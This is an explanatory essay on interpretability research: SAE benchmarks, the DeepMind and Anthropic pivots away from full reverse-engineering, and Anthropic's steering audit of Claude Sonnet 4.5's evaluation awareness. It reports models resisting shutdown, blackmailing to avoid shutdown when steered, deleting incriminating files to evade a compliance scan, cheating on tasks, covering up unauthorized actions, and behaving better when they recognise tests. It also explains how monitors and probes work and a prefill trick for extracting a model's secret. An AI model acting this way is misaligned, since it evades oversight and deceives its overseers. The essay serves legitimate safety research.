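*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of detecting 500 concepts in text, and also of steering a model to include each concept in its answers. It used two Gemma 2 models, with about two and nine billion parameters. For steering, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low.

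| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to do both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest white-box methods. Researchers average the activations of texts that contain a concept, subtract the average for texts that don't, and use the result as the concept's direction. This method beat the SAE on both tasks. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, also beat the SAE at detection.

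Poor labels explain some of the SAEs' loss to simpler methods. The 500 concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, so the detection score of 0.695 partly depends on whether those labels are accurate. When Wu and colleagues instead used labeled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, detection rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

Jørgensen and Hansen later tried to improve the SAE steering result with better labels. They matched SAE features to the tags that people put on posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, kept only the 50 best matches in each run, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the sites' topics, SAE steering in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model then matched AxBench's score for LoRA, though it stayed below prompting. The comparison with LoRA may favor the SAE, because the LoRA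 score came from the original AxBench concepts, and prompting also did better on the new ones, perhaps because the tags were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and think this makes it less useful in products.

### Why reconstruction scores were a poor guide

Before these tests, researchers mostly judged a new SAE design by how small its reconstruction error was at a given level of sparsity. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress this way through much of 2024. The designs did improve, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what a lower but nonzero error implied about what SAEs could do. The team thought it had learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

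Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the directions that make them up. They built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 directions they had chosen, so they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. As in real models, some directions appeared often and many only rarely. Four leading SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the best recovered 43%. The rare directions that the SAEs missed are like the exceptions that worried Hendrycks and Hiscott. Applying this result to real models assumes that their activations are also sums of many overlapping directions. The recent work on neurons gives some reason to doubt this, at least for MLP neurons.

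The same researchers then compared SAEs trained on a real model with restricted versions. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and making targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). A high score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The results don't prove that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, since the restricted versions could still learn a good deal.

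Another control, like the one that exposed flaws in saliency maps, uses models with random parameters. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes SAEs trained on such language models, which contain nothing learned for an SAE to find. In many settings, their labels and reconstructions scored about as well as those from trained models. Smith and colleagues also point out that an SAE could have a high average label score even if a few unreadable features did all the reconstruction, as long as its many other features each stood for a trivial pair of words.

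Researchers have since built broader test suites, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found problems with the standard one, SAEBench. Two of its measures sometimes got worse the longer an SAE trained. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design three times each, with different random starting points. On nine of 34 measures, each round produced a different winner. Only seven measures reliably told the variants apart, and four of those measured reconstruction. This may help explain why the field relied on reconstruction for so long, because it gives clear, repeatable rankings, even though those rankings are a poor guide to usefulness. The most reliable measure not based on reconstruction was a probing test that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study.

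### Finding things nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from detection and steering, where someone names a concept first and then uses a tool to act on it. A person who can name a concept can usually describe it in a prompt or collect examples of it, and both work well. An SAE has an advantage when nobody knows which concept matters, because it produces a long list of candidates that a researcher can search for ones that predict an outcome, such as which news headlines people click on. DeepMind's team reached a similar view. It credits SAEs with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place, and with helping researchers extract a hidden goal. OpenAI has also used an SAE to find features associated with misaligned "personas".

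In the harmful-intent project, Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE features best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They cleaned the data before running the main comparison. The linear probe outperformed the SAE, but its near-perfect score on shifted data was partly due to the SAE, because the team doubted that it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

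SAEs also need to be compared with simpler methods for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences and conflicted with many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A vote among three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. An ordinary probe revealed the same errors, but the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences, as expected, since it had never learned from the bad labels. A newer alternative is to use the model's own neurons. If they are as sparse a basis as SAE features, as Arora and colleagues found, researchers could search them for unexpected patterns without training a second network.

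Discovery is also hard to measure, and showcase examples can mislead. After Anthropic published SAE features from one of its Claude models, Casper objected in *EIS XIII* (2024) that the work consisted of illustrative examples and cherry-picked demonstrations. He thought it did not yet show that SAEs could compete on the diagnostic and debugging tasks that would improve safety.

### Whether a feature's description predicts its effect

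A researcher who searches thousands of features has to rely on their descriptions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a small experiment on whether those descriptions predict what a feature does. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but reconstructs the outputs of later layers instead of its own input.

When someone asks the model for the color of grass, several features related to green become active. Two of them have nearly the same standard description, which is based on the texts that activate them most and the words they directly make more likely. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other doesn't change the answer. The second feature is related to the numerical codes that computers use for colors. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the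 code for blue.

To test this more widely, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank each group from most to least likely to have the effect, and scored it by normalized rank:

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features in the group − 1)

A score of 0 means the correct feature always ranked first, and random guessing averages 0.5. The score was 0.457 with only the texts that activate each feature, and 0.446 after adding the words each feature promotes. Also adding information about which later features each one influences helped more, lowering the score to 0.355. In a group of five, that would put the correct feature between second and third on average.

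The groups were designed to contain similar-looking features, so labels probably predict effects better in ordinary cases. There were only ten groups, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary. But audits often involve choosing among similar-looking features. The same researchers found several features related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. The model normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses. Amplifying one of the features made it blackmail, but amplifying the others did not. A developer who chose a feature to monitor by its description could easily have chosen one that does not drive the behavior.

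### What a loss to a baseline proves

If a linear probe already catches the harmful requests, an SAE that flags the same ones would not change the decision, even if what it finds is true. Losing to a baseline proves nothing more than that about a decision. Smith and colleagues could not tell why their SAE lost. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts in the model, the SAE may have missed some of the concepts involved, or its features may capture accidental patterns as readily as meaningful ones. Only some of these explanations would mean that the SAE gives a false picture of the model. A win would not prove the picture accurate either, since the "living room" feature was almost perfect until someone tested it in French.

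Linear probes and difference in means are also white-box methods, so when they beat an SAE, the result supports the reverse-engineering claim but not the white-box claim. Prompting is a black-box method, so its win in steering does support the white-box claim. None of the tests involved a frontier model or an actual decision by a developer, but they suggest that a developer with a known problem would have had little reason to choose an SAE.

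DeepMind's team made SAEs a lower priority as a result and moved toward more practical work. Even so, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team behind the 113-dataset study, says that some future form of SAE might still be useful for understanding, monitoring and controlling models. Such benchmarks are a poor test of whether SAEs are good at discovery, because each task begins with a concept that someone has already named. Better evidence would be an investigation of a real model in which an SAE revealed a problem that behavioral tests and simpler white-box methods had missed, and the developer then acted on it.

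## Why former advocates gave up on full reverse-engineering

The disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders were one of several reasons leading interpretability teams stopped trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of course in December 2025, and Anthropic's team explained its own a year later. Both teams had been prominent advocates of full reverse-engineering, and both still work with models' internals.

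### What the advocates had hoped for

In 2021, Anthropic researchers described mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse-engineer a language model's computations, much as a programmer might turn machine code back into readable source code. In a passage that testingthewaters quotes, they hoped this would explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built.

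In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei was still confident. He wanted a tool like an MRI scanner. A developer could scan a model, adjust its training, and scan it again to see whether the change worked, as a doctor does before and after prescribing a drug. He compared behavioral tests for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists.

He also thought interpretability was in a race with AI progress, because systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, well before the end of the five to ten years he had allowed for developing a dependable scan. He therefore wanted more researchers to join the field, and export controls on chips to give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, part of which they could spend on interpretability. He did not want governments to mandate scans, because the practice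 was so new that nobody knew what a law should require.

Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. A scan could do this while leaving much of the model's computation unexplained, so a team could give up on complete reverse-engineering and still pursue that goal.

### Nanda's change of mind

Nanda warned against expecting too much from such scans in a 2025 post titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Its main distinction, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), is that interpretability may "demonstrate" misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." Nanda later told Wiblin that he had been trying to correct some people's belief that they could not trust a neural network without interpreting it, and could trust it once they had. He did not think any area of safety research could offer that much confidence.

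Wiblin suggested a reason for this in the same interview. Even if researchers understood 90% of what happens in a model, deception could be in the other 10%. A new model's deception might also leave different traces from those researchers had learned to recognize in older models.

Interpretability of the kind Nanda expects is much more likely to stop a release than to justify one. A scan that reveals a plan to deceive users is a good reason to hold a model back, but a clean scan is a weak reason to release it.

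He also thought that researchers settle too easily on one explanation of a result. His example was a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced its old knowledge. Later work showed that such an edit can add a second, much stronger record and leave the first in place. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered Rome. An unlearning method that only hides dangerous knowledge could similarly mislead a developer into thinking the knowledge was gone.

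By July 2025, Nanda had moved from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He saw it as one layer of defense among several. Henry quotes him as saying that such a layer is worth having if it "has some signal and is de-correlated", meaning that it misses different things from the other layers. If a monitor of written reasoning misses 20% of harmful actions and a probe misses 50%, only 10% get past both when their misses are independent. But if the probe catches only actions that the monitor also catches, 20% still get through.

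### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on December 1, 2025. One of them, Bilal Chughtai, had co-written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which listed many hopes for the field, earlier that year. Their team at Google DeepMind wrote that it had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, both its own and others', and that most existing techniques struggled with the behavior that now mattered, which tends to involve large models reasoning at length and acting as agents in complex environments.

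In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, the team explained why long reasoning is hard to interpret. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can do.) A language model runs once for each token it writes, and most mechanistic methods explain a single run. A reasoning model may run thousands of times on one problem. At each step it picks the next token partly at random, and that token becomes part of the input to every later step.

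This makes the usual experiments hard to interpret. A researcher can test whether a sentence mattered by deleting it and letting the model continue, but the model may then change direction for reasons that have little to do with the sentence. If the researcher rewrites the sentence instead, the new version may be one the model would never have produced, so its reaction may be unrepresentative. Google DeepMind's researchers think these problems are solvable and have supervised work that made some progress. One method draws 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, then compares how often each set reaches the right answer. This shows which sentences matter, but it doesn't explain the computation inside any of them.

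Other obstacles make it hard to explain even a single run of a model. When researchers disable one component, other parts of the network may compensate, so the experiment understates the component's normal role. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. Some researchers have tried to build models that are interpretable from the start, but the team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for frontier models.

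DeepMind's researchers came to think that a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind its behavior. They think the network also has a long tail of messy rules of thumb that matter for performance. They credit the field's successes to the legible part and see little progress on the rest. The dangerous exceptions that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about could well be in that long tail.

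The team also changed its approach because models had improved. Researchers had theorized for years about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, but they hardly saw it before 2025. By the end of that year they could study it in real models, along with other worrying behavior such as cheating on tasks. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it especially values results within two to five, in case AGI arrives that soon.

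### A distant goal, a proxy task and the simplest method

The team's new procedure starts with a distant goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as identifying hidden goals in powerful future AI systems. Nobody can test this directly because the systems don't exist yet, so researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on current models and that should track progress toward the North Star. For hidden goals, the proxy can be an exercise like the one Amodei cited, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others look for it.

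Proxy tasks can mislead. In one such experiment, the dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the team's solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly writes "I should lie now", which would score perfectly on a bad benchmark but miss strategic deception. They advise people to keep trying to break their own proxies, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, objects that they never explain how to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. The objection is serious because the goal usually concerns future models, which aren't yet available to check the proxy against.

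The last step is to try the simplest methods first and build something new only when they fail. For example, to extract a secret that a model has been trained to keep, a researcher can force its answer to begin with words like "My secret is" and let it finish the sentence. This crude trick turned out to be the best available method. The team followed the same rule when it investigated shutdown resistance, so it went no further than prompts and the model's written reasoning. The resulting explanation did not cover every model. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt gave shutdown absolute priority, and DeepMind's researchers could not investigate because those models are closed.

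The procedure lets researchers explore a promising topic for a limited time, ideally two weeks, before they look for a task that tests what they think they have found. In one project, researchers compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it had been trained from. The largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially those where the reasoning model went back over its work with a word like "Wait". The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

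Reading transcripts also helped with a frontier model. The team used language models to search transcripts from the reinforcement learning of Google's Gemini 3 Pro for strange behavior. The search needed only the text, and it turned up some evaluation awareness and signs of frustration, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading". Google briefly discussed this work in the model's safety report.

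### Anthropic's reasons

Lindsey's December 2026 update describes the Anthropic team's former goal as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now focuses on research it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic describes the change as a move from mapping internal mechanisms to applying its methods to real models.

The update acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey's main reasons concern what Anthropic now needs. The first is the worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less as they improve.

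The second is that the company has more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Lindsey's team has worked on several investigations, including one into an incident during AISI's cybersecurity testing. He writes that these cases often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which a transcript may not show.

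His third reason is that Anthropic wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Training meant to shape Claude's character often changes its behavior only in narrow contexts, and behavioral tests can miss this if they resemble the training too closely. If developers better understood how models generalize, they could predict which kinds of training will carry over to other contexts.

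Anthropic therefore kept Amodei's aim of finding problems inside a model but changed its method. The tools that now look most promising translate activations into text, and they already support Anthropic's production monitors. Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Weeks before 2027, Anthropic had made progress toward the target but still could not reliably detect problems.

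### The case for staying ambitious

Many researchers still pursue the goal that these teams dropped. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a 2025 review of technical AI safety research, estimated the equivalent of 100 to 200 people working on it full time. It names, among others, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who replied to DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding mechanisms helps most when two explanations predict the same outward behavior, as they may if a model is scheming. He also expects knowledge of why a method works to carry over better to future models, which may differ greatly from current ones. He points to progress on finding simpler circuits, including his own work on models trained with most of their weights set to zero, an approach DeepMind's team doubted because of its cost.

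The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical safety research, has a more mathematical version of the ambitious program. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, explains that ARC hopes to detect structure as it forms during a model's training and use it to estimate how often the finished model would fail catastrophically. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate. The method would not require a catastrophic failure to turn up in testing. It also avoids part of the compression argument, since a computer can use the structure even if no one can hold it in mind. But the method is still a research plan, and ARC has not yet developed everything it would need to apply it to a frontier model.

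Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the reasoning behind the pivot in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He argued that it is almost impossible to know in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. He thought that demanding a path to impact within ten years would drive people away from this kind of work. He considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than some other safety research, but still saw it as part of a wider retreat from trying to solve the alignment problem.

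Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the kind of incremental work Ngo was criticizing. DeepMind's team conceded that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and said its members disagreed about how much of it to do. But the team thought that curiosity-driven work was already overrepresented because researchers enjoy it, and that great ideas are hard to identify before anyone has pursued them. Newton and Darwin are examples chosen with hindsight, and they leave out the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing.

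Ngo's examples are a much stronger argument against needing a North Star goal than against needing a proxy task. Newton may not have known what mechanics would be useful for, but he could check it against the orbits of the planets. DeepMind's researchers accept that a distant goal matters less to someone who only wants to understand networks, but they still want that person to test each insight with a prediction.

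Anthropic's best-known pragmatic result gives Ngo some support. DeepMind's team opens its case with that result, the pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Lindsey's team steered the model away from believing it was being tested. The work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told DeepMind's researchers that objective tasks help him validate results but not find them, and that he is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's team considers this reasonable for people with good judgment and early access to new frontier models, but doubts that most researchers have both.

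*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that pragmatic work combines the drawbacks of two approaches, because researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but are judged against black-box methods that don't require it. The post predicts that people will stop judging interpretability by whether it teaches anyone about the model and judge it by whether it improves a chosen result, because an improved number is easier to recognize. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text. The tool can't show which part of an activation led to which part of its description, and it may describe thoughts that the activation doesn't contain.

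Researchers can limit this danger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies of the tool with other methods, including changes to the prompt. DeepMind's researchers also argue that a proxy task can measure understanding directly. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and an experiment can test that. A developer can act on a true finding without knowing how the tool produced it, but if the tool sometimes invents findings, each one needs this kind of check.

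### How much the retreat concedes

DeepMind's team answered "Maybe?" to the charge that it was giving up, and agreed that, in a strictly technical sense, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering. This is good evidence for the reverse-engineering version of the skeptical claim, because a finding from full reverse-engineering can't have changed a decision about a frontier model if nobody has fully reverse-engineered one. The admission is also credible because it came from people who had spent years on the approach and could see how their own companies used it.

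Pressure from Google might have encouraged the team to choose practical work, but the researchers deny this and point out that several people outside AI companies had argued for the same approach. Hendrycks, one of the earliest skeptics, thanked Nanda in the comments for writing openly about the change, since "Most people pivot quietly", and called the outcome entirely foreseeable.

DeepMind's researchers can't rule out that the ambitious program would work with more time and investment, and they describe it as one bet among several. Their judgment is about what an additional researcher should do now. The retreat gives little support to the white-box claim, because the same researchers report useful safety work with models' internals. They regard the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case of interpretability researchers repairing a broken evaluation of a frontier model, and they favor probes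 as misuse monitors that need little compute.

### Whether "interpretability" changed its meaning

A skeptic could object that the field has kept its claim to usefulness by changing what counts as interpretability. It promised something like source code, and its advocates now offer probes and steering vectors as proof that it works. DeepMind's team gives some support to this objection. It asks whether its new approach is really mechanistic interpretability, answers that it isn't, and adds that the label is unimportant. The team sorts methods by what they use and what they are for:

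| | To understand or explain behavior | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing the circuit behind an answer | Other uses of internals, such as steering a model or detecting misuse with a probe |
| Black-box | Black-box interpretability, such as reading written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

The team once worked only in the top left box, but its work now includes everything except standard machine learning. The team considers steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a white-box success but not an interpretability success, because the researchers used the model's internals to control its behavior without much understanding of what they were changing.

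DeepMind's team doesn't think sparse autoencoders ever amounted to reverse-engineering, because the autoencoders leave too much error and describe what a model represents rather than the mechanisms that use it. Much of the research called mechanistic interpretability was therefore already broader than the 2021 description before the pivot.

The objection is strongest on whether reverse-engineering deserves the credit. In the Sonnet audit, the best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the years of work toward near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this audit. His team still argues that interpretability researchers were the best people for the job because they had learned to work with model internals. That is a reason to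 value their training, but it doesn't make the result a product of reverse-engineering. Steering is closer to the representation engineering that Hendrycks had recommended instead.

Whether the skeptical claim can be tested also depends on how interpretability is defined. If it includes reading written reasoning, as it does in the team's wider scope, the claim is clearly too strong, because developers routinely use that reasoning to investigate and monitor their models. The white-box claim excludes written reasoning but covers probes and steering, so the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a fair test of it.

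## Steering a model so that it cannot tell it is being tested

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers ran what they believed was the first pre-release white-box audit of a frontier model. Defenders of interpretability cite this audit more than any other. Sonnet 4.5 recognized many of the tests meant to catch misbehavior, so its good scores were hard to trust. The researchers altered its activations to make it treat the tests as real situations, then measured its behavior.

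### Why good scores became hard to trust

Developers test alignment partly with honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In one Anthropic honeypot, the model plays an AI assistant that has been sharing its company's proprietary techniques with students. The assistant learns from emails that a compliance scan may soon expose this, and that a maintenance window will let it delete the incriminating files without leaving a record.

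Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model misbehaved in none of 100 such scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 remarked in more than 80% of the scenarios that the situation looked like a test. In a broader audit, one Claude model invented situations and played the other parts while a second model responded. About 13% of those transcripts contained such remarks or related refusals. In one, a simulated user reversed their political opinion every time the model disagreed. The third time, the model replied that people don't change their minds this way and that it thought the user was testing it.

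Anthropic's researchers had noticed that models rarely do anything harmful after saying they may be in a test. Discarding those transcripts and scoring the rest would have worked only if a model always mentioned its suspicions. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates.

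The model's internals gave some evidence that it recognized tests without saying so. The researchers trained an SAE on a snapshot from the later stages of training, then compared an early snapshot with the finished model. On the honeypots, a feature for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other. They measured only the honeypot prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not explain the rise. Because AISI found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at identifying tests when asked to, Anthropic suspected that the model could already recognize tests early in this stage of training, and that further training made the recognition more prominent.

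The researchers also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and where Sonnet 4.5's scores differed from Sonnet 4's, the researchers increased the difference. The exaggerated version's output mentioned testing more often and earlier, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5's output had not mentioned it.

### How the researchers suppressed the recognition

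They needed a direction in the activations that stood for being in a test. One way to get it is to write two short prompts that differ mainly in that idea. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Another described the assistant either as undergoing testing through a simulated conversation or simply as having a conversation. The researchers ran both prompts through the model, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and subtracted:

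v = a(test) − a(real)

Most of what the two prompts have in common cancels out, so the steering vector v should mainly reflect the difference between a test and a real situation. The researchers then ran the honeypots and changed the activation h at every token:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. For example, if the test prompt gives the activation (2, 1, 0) and the real one gives (1, 1, 2), then v is the difference, (1, 0, −2). With α = 0.5, subtracting αv from a honeypot's activation of (3, 2, −1) gives (2.5, 2, 0).

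Anthropic tried four vectors made this way and ten SAE features. Four of the features had become more active during training, and the others had labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". The researchers set the strength by trial and error, since a weak change does nothing and a strong one makes the model incoherent. They used a classifier to exclude garbled answers.

### What the steered model did

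All 14 vectors made the model remark on tests much less often. Some also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of the 100 honeypots, though most vectors produced rates of 5% or less. In the scenario about the students, the model normally refused to delete the files. With one vector subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted them. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that the model may have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

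The effect depended heavily on the scenarios:

| Test set | Remarks on a test, unsteered | Misbehavior, unsteered | Misbehavior, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 general honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The steered Sonnet 4.5 still did far better than Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved in more than 40% of the research sabotage scenarios. Steering also made the model behave worse on a sample of 50 prompts from the broader audit. When it misbehaved, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it did not pursue harmful goals of its own. The finished model did not behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of these experiments. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and in some cases misbehaved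 more often than Sonnet 4.

Google DeepMind's team later described the original tests as measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic concluded only that awareness explained part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on certain tests, and its results support this weaker claim better. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, made a similar case from behavior alone. In his review *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, he pointed out that the model had also improved in situations it could easily meet in real use, where it could not know it was being tested.

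### The controls and the sparse autoencoders

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so as a control Anthropic also steered with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced the model's remarks about being tested less than the chosen ones did, and they caused no misbehavior on the honeypots.

This control suits the SAE features better than the vectors from contrasting prompts. The researchers gave all the SAE vectors the same length but multiplied the prompt vectors by a shared constant, so their lengths differed. The comparison between the two kinds is therefore not at equal strength. DeepMind's finding that SAE features did no better than a vector from one pair of prompts still counts against SAE features, because a pair of short sentences takes far less work to produce than an SAE. In the broader audit, the vectors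 that caused several kinds of bad behavior included one SAE vector and one prompt vector.

The SAE was more useful for discovery, since it showed that features related to fakery had grown during training. But the transcripts had already shown the model remarking on tests more often as training went on, and Anthropic cited both findings as reasons to focus the audit on evaluation awareness.

### What Anthropic changed

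Anthropic based the release decision on tests of dangerous capabilities. It assigns its models to AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards as models become more capable. It released Sonnet 4.5 with Level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out risks that call for them and because the model did better than Opus 4.1 on many tests. The model remained well below the thresholds for Level 4. Anthropic did not mention the steering experiments in its account of the decision, and it did not report changing the model's training because of them.

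Anthropic also gave reasons, all based on the model's behavior, for trusting its alignment results despite the model's suspicions. The model had behaved similarly in later training, in tests, and in pilot use inside and outside the company. In many test scenarios that were less obviously artificial, it never remarked on being tested.

The audit may have influenced how Anthropic tests its models. In response to early warning signs of evaluation awareness, the company added a realism filter to its automated audit. Another Claude model checked each message before it reached the model under test and could reject messages with obviously unrealistic elements. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behavior by about 5%. Anthropic did not specify which warning signs prompted the filter. The model's remarks about being tested would have been reason enough, so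 the filter is not good evidence that a white-box finding changed anything.

Remarks about being tested also appear to have driven a choice about Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that followed. Anthropic left out the full results of a honeypot suite about blackmail, murder and financial crime because Haiku 4.5 so often said that the scenarios were tests. The company assumed that the model also recognized them when it didn't say so.

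### How the method fared on later models

Evaluation awareness proved hard to remove by changing the training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker noted that Claude Opus 4.5 finished training with about as much verbalized awareness as Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure. The speaker's own team had removed examples showing awareness from a small training run meant to reduce scheming, and awareness still rose. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a test by Apollo in which Meta's Muse Spark also showed awareness. The model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

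Steering gave less striking results on later Claude models. On one of them, the same kinds of vectors again made the model mention being tested less often, but had little effect on misbehavior. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview for its 2026 system card. Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about tests than Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because it refused more often and phrased its refusals differently. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, steering made it more willing to help with misuse but had limited effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. This resembles the result for Sonnet 4.5, which mostly complied with bad requests when steered.

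In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on tests significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations could also largely distinguish tests from real use. The company described the effects on behavior so far as "only modest".

The newest models recognize tests even more often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The pseudonymous cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's audit flagged 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts for test awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audit counts a transcript if a reading of the model's internals connects its awareness to a concrete choice or action.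 cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior, or even in which direction, although steering was meant to supply one.

A simple prompt change can sometimes also give a black-box measurement of the effect that cheema wanted Anthropic to report. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence at the start, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment, chosen because it had previously shown the clearest change. A prompt is less useful for convincing a model that it is not being tested, because a model that already suspects a test may not believe the prompt.

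### Results on open models

Outside researchers have tried steering models with public weights. The August 2026 study *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* steered models toward recognizing that they were being tested and measured how much this increased mentions of testing in their outputs. The largest increase in a judge's score was about 0.7 for Olmo3-7B Think and about 0.2 for the larger Olmo3-32B Think. At high strengths, steering could also damage the models' general performance.

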